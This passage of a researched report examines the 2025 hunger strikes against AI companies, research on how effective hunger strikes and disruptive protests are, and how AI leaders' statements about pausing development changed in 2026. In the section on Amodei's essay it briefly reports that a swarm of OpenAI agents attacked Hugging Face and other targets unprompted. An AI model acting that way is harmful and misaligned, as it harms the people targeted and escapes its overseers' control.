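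Reichstadter might have answered that Anthropic did owe him a duty because it was endangering his life, but that was the claim he was trying to get the public to accept. Jailers can't deny that they have power over a prisoner, but Anthropic could simply decline to discuss whether it had power over Reichstadter. Samin said that he had once risked an unjust prosecution and a long prison term, and had considered when he would go on hunger strike in prison.

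### A norm against risking one's life

Besides objecting to the tactic, Samin thought the community should strongly presume that anyone who decides to sacrifice their life for the cause has made a mistake, especially if people who share their values disagree with them about the likely consequences. He wrote that the movement did not need martyrs and that the strikers' lives were part of what it was fighting for.

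One reader disagreed with the principle, saying "the math is trivial". With about eight billion people alive, the reader argued, someone who values every life equally, including their own, should be willing to die to lower the chance of human extinction by more than about one in eight billion. The reader added that moral rules against risking lives mainly protect other people. Medical ethics, for instance, is more lenient toward researchers who experiment on themselves than toward those who experiment on others.

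Samin said that he too would die to reduce the risk by a fairly small amount, but he doubted that people who believe they face this choice really do. The calculation above compares a sacrifice with doing nothing, but someone who cares this much about AI would normally spend the rest of their life working on the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's death would reduce the risk by one in a hundred million and their remaining career would reduce it by one in a million. The death would easily pass the eight-billion test but leave humanity in more danger than the career would.

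The best argument for having a rule is that no one knows these quantities even roughly, and a frightened person is likely to overestimate the value of their own sacrifice. Another reader therefore favoured a firm moral rule that people follow even when their own calculation goes against it. This reader thought that history has enough useless martyrs to justify such a rule, and that it would also protect people in despair, who need help and might otherwise see the cause as a reason to die.

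Samin's version asks activists to defer to their community, which may be wrong. If its members underrate protest, as the reviewer of the evidence suspected, deferring would stop activists from trying the tactics that the community has misjudged. The rule is much easier to accept for sacrifices that can't be undone, since an activist who wrongly gives up a fast can start again.

Trazzi, Sheremet and Callender could have accepted a norm against dying for the cause and still fasted exactly as they did. Trazzi stopped on medical advice, Sheremet had announced his limit, and Callender set limits for his health before he began. But the norm would have constrained Reichstadter, who gave no clear end point.

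The participants also disagreed about whether to voice these criticisms while the men were fasting. One asked for solidarity with people making a personal sacrifice, and pointed out that the strikers or their friends would probably read the criticism. Samin replied that if a community keeps quiet to avoid undermining someone's sacrifice, more people will make needless sacrifices because nobody will have learned from the first. He asked others to tell him if he ever did something stupid.

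Samin and the reader who had wanted the forum to hide Reichstadter's statement both hoped to prevent imitation, but they proposed opposite methods. Samin's has the advantage that potential imitators can read the argument against the fast. A more moderate participant suggested telling the strikers plainly that one did not endorse their sacrifice and hoped someone would help them stop. Samin said this was basically his view.

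### What each side predicted

Samin invited Trazzi to post predictions that they could use to judge the fasts at the end of the year. Few of the forecasts people made were precise, but some can be checked.

| Prediction in September 2025 | Who made it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The strikes will not work, and are likelier to marginalise the cause than to bring it into the mainstream | Samin | Whether a company grants a demand; surveys of people who heard about the fasts |
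| Experts on how movements succeed would judge these strikes poorly | Samin | Ask them |
| If Hassabis responds, Amodei will not look much more like a villain for staying silent | Samin, who offered to bet on it | Untested, since Hassabis did not respond during the fasts |
| The London fast will do more good than harm | Trazzi | Depends on what counts as good; needs an estimate of what would have happened without it |
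| If he fasts, others might too | Trazzi | Correct, as Sheremet joined him |
| Most likely, all the strikers will continue for 10 to 20 days and then stop | A reader | Correct only for Sheremet, who lasted 16 days; Trazzi lasted 7 and Reichstadter 30 |
| Nobody is likely to die | A reader | Correct |
| The fasts may push the public image of AI protest towards Stop AI's | Trazzi's acquaintance | Compare how the press described the movement before and after |

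Samin also said he would change his mind, at least somewhat, if coverage with a good message went viral in the United States. He did not say how many readers that would take. Some large outlets covered the fasts, but nothing suggests that most Americans heard of them.

Trazzi's prediction is the hardest to test. He presented his documentary as his answer to Samin and argued that the fast had influenced people at Google DeepMind. Samin could accept this and still think Trazzi would have achieved more by spending those months working on something else.

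### Opinion in late 2026

In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli (2026) discussed the demonstration held on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed on the stock market. He found it encouraging that the protest drew a good crowd and press coverage even though its organisers had only a couple of days to plan it, but he thought it was much too friendly to the company.

Some signs had inside jokes that a passerby would not understand. One read "What did METR see?", a reference to an organisation that evaluates AI models and had been given access to Anthropic's internal data. Another, addressed to Anthropic, read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier." One speaker ended by shouting "shut it down!", got cheers, and then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli argued that all this would look like a family squabble to a reporter, and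 that nobody would think the matter urgent if the protesters would not say so plainly.

He found the reason in Michel Justen's reporting on the protest, where one interviewee admitted to feeling conflicted "because we actually like these people". Many critics of Anthropic know its employees and think well of them. That helps with an appeal to conscience, which was one of the arguments for fasting outside Anthropic in 2025. A sign about a broken promise may embarrass an employee who remembers the promise but means little to somebody watching on television, so organisers have to decide which audience they are addressing. The speaker's correction was also accurate, because the organisers had called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, not on the whole company.

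In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on the day of the listing, Williams (2026) argued more broadly that effective altruism had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, and that humanists should lead the opposition to those companies.

On 2 December, with Callender on his tenth day without food, Pho reported that AI safety advocates were still less open to drastic measures than their warnings of apocalypse might suggest. This reluctance need not be hypocritical. Samin, for example, thinks extinction is more likely than not, but he opposed the fasts because he expected them to fail. His reasoning also applies to blockades, since someone who expects a disaster has especially strong reason not to waste effort on tactics that don't work. PauseAI has a firm rule against breaking the law, but fasting is legal, so the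 rule doesn't settle the dispute over hunger strikes.

Williams's accusation suggests a less flattering explanation, that some advocates avoid confrontation because they would be confronting friends, colleagues or possible employers. Both explanations may be true, of different people or of the same person. If Williams is even partly right, Samin's proposal that activists defer to their community before making a sacrifice is weaker, because some of the people they would consult have personal reasons to want the protests outside Anthropic to stay polite.

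## What research says about hunger strikes and disruptive protest

Samin and Trazzi disagreed partly about questions that social scientists study, such as how often hunger strikes win concessions and whether extreme protests turn people against a cause. Researchers know a fair amount about blockades and vandalism but much less about hunger strikes, and most of what they know about hunger strikes concerns prisoners making demands of governments.

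### A success rate of 75 percent

For *Starving for change* (2008), Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm collected reports of hunger strikes between 1906 and 2004 from the New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's Worldwide Online, a digest of world news. They concluded that the strikes were typically small, brief and "relatively successful tactics against the state".

Delmas, a philosopher who defends prisoners' right to hunger strike, reports in *The Right to Hunger Strike* (2023) that 75.5 percent of the strikes in this sample had positive outcomes. About 32 percent of the strikes took place in prison, and 48.6 percent of those succeeded, a figure that Scanlan gave her by email. She describes the sample as "thousands" of strikes in that article, but as more than a thousand in her essay for Inquest.

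If prison strikes made up 31.9 percent of the sample and succeeded 48.6 percent of the time, strikes outside prison must have succeeded about 88 percent of the time for the overall rate to be 75.5 percent. Taken at face value, this means that hunger strikers outside prison nearly always gain something, which is hard to believe.

Part of the explanation may be what researchers count as success. By Delmas's account, a strike succeeds if the authorities meet the demands and fails if it ends without any gains, so strikes that win partial gains fall in between. In March 2015, for example, about 40 prisoners at Ohio's highest-security prison stopped eating in protest at new restrictions. By the fifth week all but one were eating again, because officials had said they would review the restrictions. That was a gain, but it wasn't what the prisoners had asked for. Someone who counts such cases as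 positive outcomes will get a much higher success rate than someone who doesn't. The Los Angeles Times report on the Ohio strike has a headline that fits the stricter view, *Prison hunger strikes in the U.S. are few, and rarely successful* (2015).

It can also be unclear whether a strike caused the concession that followed it. In 2013, more than 30,000 prisoners in California joined a hunger strike over indefinite solitary confinement. Prisoners there have had some success after mass strikes, but officials said many of the policy changes were already under way.

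Delmas thinks the usual coding is too narrow in another way, because a striker who dies or is force-fed may still win over the public. Bobby Sands, an Irish republican who died on hunger strike in 1981, became a martyr. At Guantánamo Bay, force-feeding turned opinion abroad against the United States, though most of the strikers stayed locked up. Winning over the public is closer to what Trazzi wanted from his fast, which was publicity. But researchers who define success as a change in public opinion have to measure that change, and they can't do so by counting press reports.

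### The strikes that newspapers miss

Press reports are often the only practical source for a study covering a century of protest, but they are selective. *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* (Earl, Martin and colleagues, 2004) reviewed research that compared newspapers with independent records of protests. Newspapers covered close to half of all events in four Swiss cities and in Madison, Wisconsin, and a much smaller share in Washington, D.C. They were more likely to cover events that were large, nearby or violent, or that drew police or counterdemonstrators. When they covered a protest, they generally got the basic facts right.

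Earl and colleagues point out that coverage of even 5 percent of events would be enough if those events were typical of the rest. The hunger strikes that reach three international publications probably aren't typical, because a government giving in to a starving prisoner is more newsworthy than a prisoner giving up after two days.

Selective newspaper coverage could greatly inflate the measured success rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 of 1,000 hunger strikes succeed. If newspapers report 60 percent of the successes and 5 percent of the failures, a researcher relying on those reports will find 120 successes and 40 failures, and will calculate a success rate of 75 percent when the true rate is 20 percent. In a less extreme case, if newspapers were only twice as likely to report a success as a failure, a published rate of 75.5 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 61 percent.

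Medical records from New Jersey's state prisons give an idea of the strikes that never become news. Prisoners there declared 292 hunger strikes between January 2005 and September 2015. Half lasted two days or less, only 5 percent lasted more than 30 days, and nobody died. Officials are known to have satisfied the prisoner in 24 cases, which is 8 percent of all the strikes but 47 percent of the 51 for which staff recorded why the strike ended. The higher figure almost exactly matches the success rate for prison strikes in Scanlan and colleagues' sample, probably by coincidence. The gap between 8 and 47 percent shows how far a success rate can depend on which strikes people document.

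People remember hunger strikes even more selectively than the press covers them. In *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, the sociologist Michael Biggs estimates that at least 10,000 Irish republicans went on hunger strike in addition to the six who died, and that those six have received far more attention than all the others combined. In the vast majority of strikes by suffragettes and republicans, either the prisoner or the authorities backed down. Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days without any of his demands being met, which makes it fairly ordinary by that standard.

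### Why a jailer has to respond

One participant in the online dispute thought that hunger strikes work best when the target has a duty of care towards the striker. Delmas explains that a hunger striker reverses a mugger's threat, in effect saying "your money or my life!", which would be an odd threat to make to a stranger. It works on prison authorities because a starving prisoner makes it hard for them to do their job, and meeting the demand may be easier than refusing.

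*Hunger strike*, in the activists' handbook Beautiful Trouble, describes the same dilemma, in which the authorities must either let the striker die or release them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't face that choice because they weren't holding anyone.

*Bodies in Protest* (2016) describes hunger strikes as typically a last resort of groups with few resources, such as prisoners and undocumented immigrants. The men who fasted in San Francisco and London had few supporters and little money, but they had more alternatives because they had the legal right to march, publish, lobby and sue. The book also notes that famous and respected people sometimes fast to use their standing in support of a cause. None of the 2025 strikers was well known outside the AI safety community.

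According to *Hunger strikes, media and politics* (2016), hunger strikers usually address the state because the public can hold it to account and feels it cannot let a fellow citizen die. Some strikers want something from a private body, but they often seek it through the state, by pressing officials to make that body respect their rights. Callender came closest to this pattern when he asked Californians to call Governor Newsom. Reichstadter, Trazzi and Sheremet directly targeted companies, where voters can't remove the chief executive.

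*Achieving justice by starvation*, a master's thesis, sorted hunger strikes reported in the media by whether they ended in concession, surrender, death or force. States appeared to learn from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths. Biggs gives the early example of Britain's 1913 "Cat and Mouse" Act, which let the government release starving prisoners and rearrest them once they had recovered. The thesis also found that strikers were slightly more likely to win concessions in countries that weren't democracies, but this result is hard to trust because a government that controls the press can keep failed strikes out of the sample.

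Governments also worry about encouraging imitators, a concern that Trazzi's acquaintance thought a company should share. Delmas quotes an Australian immigration minister who defended force-feeding an asylum seeker by saying that if he gave in to "emotional blackmail", hundreds or thousands of people would go on hunger strike the next day.

### How the public reacts to extreme protest

Research on disruptive protest is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign people to read about either a disruptive protest or a milder one and compare their reactions. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six such experiments and preregistered three, publishing their plans before collecting data. By Psyciencia's count, 3,399 people took part. The protests supported left-wing and right-wing causes, including animal rights and opposition to abortion, and the extreme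 tactics included blocking highways and vandalising property. Participants consistently gave less support to movements that used extreme tactics.

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer teaches, the dilemma in the paper's title is that disruption can get the attention of people in power but reduces public support for the activists. Feinberg and colleagues define an extreme protest as one that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. A hunger striker sitting quietly on the pavement does not fit that definition. The chain on OpenAI's doors in February 2025 probably does, though it would have been more disruptive on a working day.

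Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, measured how much support a group lost when it used radical tactics. In the first of two experiments, about 1,100 people read about an invented animal rights group. Some read that the group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic, kept people from entering meat producers' offices and poured blood and entrails on streets and delivery trucks, and that some of its members advocated violence. Average support was 3.94 for the peaceful version of the group and 2.99 for the radical one, a drop of about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals differ.

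The group's aims mattered more than its tactics. When it wanted to end all use of animals for food instead of improving conditions on farms, average support fell from 4.46 to 2.53, more than one standard deviation. Stop AI wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and on models as capable as GPT-4, so it might have been unpopular even without disruptive protests. But most people had settled habits and opinions about eating meat, and fewer had them about superintelligence.

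It is less certain that extreme tactics damage the cause itself. Feinberg and colleagues found that they did in five of their six experiments. In the experiment reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, people who read about extreme actions were less willing than a control group to join the movement and less favourable to policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme actions reduced support further. But Simpson and colleagues found no such damage in either of their experiments.

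The psychologist Nylund and his colleagues described peaceful rallies to some participants and blockades with spray paint to others, as reported in Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). The extreme tactics made people dislike the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for climate action. The samples were 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. If the British participants were split evenly between the two descriptions, the study would miss a small drop in support, of 0.14 standard deviations, about two times in three. The result is evidence against a large backlash, but the study could easily have missed a small one.

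James Ozden, a researcher who studies protest, raises a different objection to all such experiments in a critique titled *Feinberg et al., 2020*. The experimenters have every participant read about the protest, but in real life few people hear of a peaceful rally, while a blockade or an attack on a painting can reach millions. The total effect is roughly the number of people who hear of a protest multiplied by the average effect on each of them. If 10,000 people hear of a rally and each becomes 2 points more favourable on some scale, the total is 20,000 points. If a million people hear of a blockade and each becomes 0.1 points more favourable, the total is 100,000.

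But if the effect on each person is negative, as Feinberg and colleagues found, a larger audience makes the total worse. The blockade's total would then be −100,000. Ozden's objection supports extreme protest only if publicity has a benefit that outweighs the dislike, such as getting people to think about an issue they had ignored. The hunger strikers' defenders hoped for this too, and the experiments don't rule it out.

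### The radical flank effect

Even an unpopular protest might help the cause by making its moderates look reasonable. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence, good or bad, that a movement's radicals have on support for its moderates. Waging Nonviolence (2022) credits the term to Herbert Haines, who studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that moderate groups gained as radical action increased. But much else changed in those years, and the causation could also run the other way, because activists may turn to radical tactics when they see moderates winning the public's attention.

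Simpson and colleagues tested the effect directly. Participants read about the group using either peaceful or radical tactics, and then all read the same description of a second, moderate group. The researchers compared opinions of the second group between the two conditions. They repeated the experiment with about 1,650 people and two invented climate groups. In the radical version, one of these groups damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The two experiments used different scales, so the last column gives each difference in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages.

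| Opinion of the moderate group | After reading about peaceful tactics | After reading about radical tactics | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: identification with it | 4.09 | 4.44 | 0.19 |
| Animal rights: support for it | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Climate: identification with it | 53.78 | 59.02 | 0.17 |
| Climate: support for it | 69.31 | 73.15 | 0.14 |
| Climate: willingness to act for it | 48.88 | 53.13 | 0.13 |

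The moderates gained a little support in both experiments. A difference of 0.14 standard deviations means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly about 54 percent of the time. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals' tactics lost them about four times as much support as the moderates gained.

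The moderate group probably gained support because it contrasted with the radical one. People who had just read about stone-throwing rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical, felt closer to the group and then supported it more. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours this result, because participants read about one group straight after the other. If weeks passed in between, people might remember only that activists for this cause behave badly.

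Radical aims alone did almost nothing to raise support for the moderates, and they may weaken the benefit of radical tactics. In the climate experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 5.1 points when the radical group had moderate aims, but by only 2.6 when its aims were also radical. The animal rights experiment shows the same pattern, with gains of 0.42 and 0.05. In both experiments, the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the smaller gains are the relevant ones for Stop AI, which has both radical aims and radical tactics.

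*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested for the same benefit in an experiment and found no evidence of it, so the benefit is not reliable even among people who have just read about both groups.

In November 2022, the group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the campaign. Within two weeks, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with greater support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study, whose four researchers included Ozden, avoids his objection to experiments because people heard about the protest as they normally would, if at all.

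The study did not randomly assign people to hear about the blockade, and a before-and-after survey cannot separate the protest's effect from that of other events, such as the United Nations' annual climate conference that same month. Comparing people whose awareness rose with those whose awareness did not helps somewhat, since both lived through the same two weeks. But someone who began following climate news because of the conference would have heard more about both organisations, and might have come to like Friends of the Earth for reasons unrelated to the blockade. Isolating the protest's effect would have required a similar population that the news of the blockade never reached.

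Unlike Just Stop Oil, the AI protesters also had no well-known moderate group in their field. Many British people already had an opinion of Friends of the Earth, but PauseAI was two years old in 2025, and people who had never heard of it couldn't come to view it more favourably.

Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain more when they publicly distance themselves from radicals, and less when opponents persuade the public that the two are the same. After Sam Kirchner disappeared, PauseAI US distanced itself from him by explaining that it had refused to let him break the law, while critics such as Weiss-Blatt blamed the whole movement's message.

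### What rain can show about marches

Michael Dickens, the participant in the online dispute who was about 90 percent confident that large nonviolent protests work, had reviewed the evidence. Some of the stronger studies in this field use rainfall as a natural experiment. Rain keeps people away from a rally but is unrelated to how a town was going to vote. If places where it stayed dry later differ politically from otherwise similar places where it rained, the larger rallies are a plausible cause. The economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues used this method to study the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009, protests against taxes and government spending. They found that places with dry weather had bigger rallies and, the following year, more Republican votes.

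This is better evidence of cause than a survey before and after a protest, because the weather varies roughly at random, like the assignment of people to groups in an experiment. But rain falls on whole regions at once, so hundreds of towns may amount to only a few independent comparisons, and a region can differ from its neighbours for many other reasons.

The method also measures only the effect of higher attendance. That is useful to PauseAI, which tries to increase the size of its marches, but it has little bearing on a fast by one man, whose presence does not depend on the weather. Dickens did not extend his confidence about marches to hunger strikes.

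### What nobody has measured

No published experiment or poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how people react to a hunger strike over AI. The polls that activists cite are about policy. In the poll Stop AI quoted, 63 percent of Americans said that regulators should prevent superintelligent AI, but that figure doesn't show what they think of people who fast or block doors for that cause.

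Researchers could test how the fasts affect public opinion without much difficulty. They could show one group a news report about Reichstadter's fast, another a report about a PauseAI march and a third an unrelated story, then ask everyone how dangerous they think AI is, whether they favour a pause and what they think of PauseAI. They would need about 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found. A short online survey of 2,400 people would probably cost less than Trazzi's documentary. The results could settle much of Samin's disagreement with the strikers' defenders, since he predicted that the fasts would make the cause look marginal.

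Such a survey could not measure the effect on employees who walked past Reichstadter every morning for a month. They were a large part of his intended audience, and only their own accounts could show whether he changed their minds.

### One to three people outside an office

The findings on extreme tactics apply fairly well to blockades, because the radical group in the animal rights experiment also kept people from entering company offices, though it did much worse things too. Stop AI's sit-ins, and the one in Anthropic's doorway in November 2026, probably made people who heard about them like the participants less. It is unclear whether they hurt the cause, and any benefit to PauseAI was probably small.

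These findings don't count against the hunger strikers, who blocked nothing and harmed only themselves. The fasts could still have put people off. In the experiments, people supported groups they could identify with, and many may find it hard to identify with a stranger who is starving himself over a danger they have never thought about. Samin's worry is therefore reasonable, but it is a guess based on studies of other tactics. The idea that the fasts made PauseAI look moderate by comparison is just as much a guess.

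Any effect on national opinion must have been tiny in either case. If 1 percent of the population read about the fasts and also knew of a moderate group, and each reacted as strongly as participants in the climate experiment, average support for the moderates would rise by about 0.04 points on a scale where it already stood near 70, a change too small for any poll to detect.

The 75.5 percent concession rate is no guide to what a company will do. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind granted anything during the 2025 fasts. If each had independently had a 75.5 percent chance of conceding, the chance of that outcome would have been only about 6 percent. Two cases prove little, but they are what one would expect if much of a hunger strike's force comes from the target's responsibility for the striker. The 48.6 percent rate for prisoners is a better starting point, but it is probably too high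 itself, and a striker outside a company should expect to do worse.

Scanlan and colleagues emphasise that hunger strikes matter for mobilising third parties, people other than the striker and the target. Of the research findings, this one applies best to the AI company strikes because it does not require the target to be a jailer. It also fits what happened after September 2025 better than the success rates do. The companies gave the strikers nothing at the time, but Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join Trazzi, and nearly 200 people marched with him the following March.

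## Whether the protests changed what company leaders say about pausing

Michaël Trazzi thinks his hunger strike eventually influenced Demis Hassabis. On 20 January 2026, twelve days after Trazzi released his documentary about the fast, Hassabis told an interviewer at Davos that he thought he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. In his report to donors, Trazzi called this statement the film's main impact. Later that year, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also called for slower development, but not for a halt.

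### What Hassabis said at Davos

Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Hassabis on a date that Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) gives as 20 January. The writer Robert Wright quoted the exchange in a newsletter, and *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces it. Chang asked Hassabis to imagine that all the other big AI companies were willing to pause developing bigger models, "to give regulation time to catch up, to give society time to adjust". She then asked, "Would you advocate for that?"

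"I think so," Hassabis replied. He said he had been "on record saying what I'd like to see happen", and that he had always dreamed of scientists collaborating as AGI came near. He wanted the best minds to "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way" in an international project like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments run jointly. But he said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

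In their letters, Trazzi and Sheremet had asked for a firmer commitment, a promise to stop developing frontier models "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so". At Davos, Hassabis said he would probably advocate a pause, but he promised nothing on Google DeepMind's behalf and could still lose the argument inside Alphabet. The CERN for AI he went on to describe would hardly be a halt either, because its scientists would still be building AGI, only together and more carefully. His condition was also stricter than the one in the letters, because he plainly thought Chinese companies counted, while the letters left that open.

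Trazzi overstated Hassabis's answer when he told donors that Hassabis "said he would pause if everyone else also pauses". The organisers of the march in March 2026, including Trazzi, were more accurate when they wrote that Hassabis had taken the first step. Wright reported that AI safety advocates applauded Hassabis online, but Wright thought the answer was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon.

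### Whether the film brought it about

Trazzi assumed that the film had "pressured Demis to make that comment" or had led the journalist to ask. He based this on the timing and on comments from his friends at Google DeepMind. His friends' comments are decent evidence that some employees saw the film, but nobody has said whether Hassabis or anyone at Bloomberg did.

Most of Hassabis's answer was not new, so it is weak evidence that the film changed his position. He said he was already on record. In May 2023 he had signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, and that October he told the Guardian that he would eventually like to see an equivalent of CERN for AI safety research. Neither amounts to supporting a pause, so "I think so" went further, but he was agreeing to an idea Chang had raised.

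In a Semafor interview that week, Hassabis also said that shortages of components such as high-bandwidth memory were holding AI back, but that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast" (excerpted in Kim, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis & The Paradox of AI Progress*). That remark can be explained without the film about a hunger strike.

The film might instead have prompted Chang's question, but nothing public shows why she asked it. Her question included Trazzi's condition that the other companies be willing, which gives the idea some support. But a journalist could have thought of that condition herself, since it is the obvious way to stop a chief executive from pointing to his competitors. Chang also spoke of a pause as giving regulators and society time to adjust, while Trazzi mainly feared AI that automates its own research.

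Chang had other possible prompts. The idea of a pause had been in the news since the open letter of March 2023. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry, and the statement got far more coverage than Trazzi's film. Chang could also have read about the hunger strike itself in September, in which case the strike would deserve some credit rather than the documentary.

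A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the timing can prove. Suppose that before Davos there was a 10 percent chance that the film had put real pressure on Hassabis or had reached Chang. If it had, suppose the chance of his endorsing a conditional pause that month was 60 percent. If it had not, suppose the chance was still 30 percent, because he was giving interviews and agreeing would cost him little. Once he has made the remark, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the film had exerted some influence as

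(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 18 percent.

The remark therefore raises the probability that the film influenced him from 10 to 18 percent. Even if it did influence him, half the time he would have said the same thing without it (a 30 percent chance, compared with 60 percent with the film), so the chance that the film made the difference is only about 9 percent. If the chance of his saying it unprompted had been 3 percent, the probability that the film influenced him would be 69 percent.

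So Trazzi's claim depends on how unexpected the remark was, and given Hassabis's record, it was not very unexpected. Trazzi had also set no deadline for Hassabis to respond, so he could have cited a similar remark in March just as easily. The longer he was prepared to wait, the more likely one was to occur by coincidence. A statement from Chang about what prompted her question would be much better evidence.

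### What the leaders said and did afterwards

The table compares the main statements and decisions of 2026 with the hunger strikers' two demands. Trazzi and Sheremet called for a conditional pause, while Reichstadter called for Anthropic to stop alone.

| 2026 | Statement or decision | Promise of a conditional pause | Stopping alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis thinks he would advocate a pause if others were willing | Partly meets | Falls short |
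| June | Anthropic expects that it would pause if others verifiably did | Partly meets, and comes closest | Falls short |
| July | Hassabis proposes a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown | Falls short | Falls short |
| September | Amodei calls for slower progress; Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree | Falls short | Falls short |
| November | Anthropic delays a training run and adopts a 14-day wait | Falls short | Falls short, though Anthropic acted alone |

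Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, which the company published on 4 June. They warned that AI systems might soon build their own successors, and thought the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. They said Anthropic would help research ways for developers to check that others had stopped. If such checks existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. heise online's *Skynet scenario* quotes the passage.

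This is very close to what Trazzi's marchers demanded outside Anthropic's headquarters eleven weeks earlier, including the independent checking. But "we expect" is a forecast, not a commitment, and nobody has built the means of checking, so Anthropic has so far made no promise that anyone could check. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, pointed out that the company had filed confidentially for its stock market listing only the week before. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, thought Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*.

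The marchers may have influenced the June essay, but Favaro and Clark had a more obvious reason to write it. By then Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its own systems.

Anthropic did not want to stop alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's later essay of the same name, Downes (2026) relayed the company's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation that was missing. In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan reports that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop while competitors continued. Within five months of Reichstadter's fast, then, the company had weakened at least its written commitment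 to stopping on its own.

In July Hassabis proposed government oversight and, potentially, a mandated pause, Semafor reported. Companies would share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch, voluntarily at first, and frontier companies could coordinate a slowdown if major risks were found. Hassabis did not say that Google would halt if its rivals did. A review before launch would not cover models that companies used only internally.

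Still, a standards body could organise a slowdown among companies that don't trust one another, which a promise from one executive cannot do. In September 2025, Mikhail Samin asked why Trazzi did not urge Hassabis to appeal to the government, and ten months later Hassabis did roughly that. "Plan A", by influential researchers, had already suggested international collaboration and a coordinated delay, and it is a likelier influence on his proposal than a film from January.

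On 5 August Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive and became chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations without the title of chief executive and answers directly to Google's head, Sundar Pichai. Engineers at the company talked about late models and a shift of power to California, which Google disputed. Nobody has connected the change with the protests, but it makes Trazzi's original request less useful, because Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory. Google's models had also fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic by then. A joint pause would have kept Google behind, so it had less reason to want one than when Trazzi protested outside its office.

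### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once. Amodei also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

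He also gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because it was helping to build its own successors, and he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unprompted. Both reasons date from after the fasts of 2025. He still thought that slowing down in 2023 had "made little sense", because models were then so weak that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He may not have named everyone who influenced him, but the reasons he gave are enough to explain the essay.

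*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Hassabis all publicly agreed with Dario Amodei within nine hours of his statement. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Trazzi had been broadly right that company leaders might follow once one of them spoke, but Amodei spoke first, not Hassabis, and Amodei asked for less than a pause.

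Amodei also argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, or Chinese projects would overtake them. David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Instead, on 29 September, both companies signed a White House accord on AI safety with Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves and press ahead. Amodei called the accord "a start".

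### The delayed training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is in tension with the June essay, in which Anthropic had wanted the world to have the option of a pause. His stated position was now further from the strikers' than Anthropic's had been in the summer.

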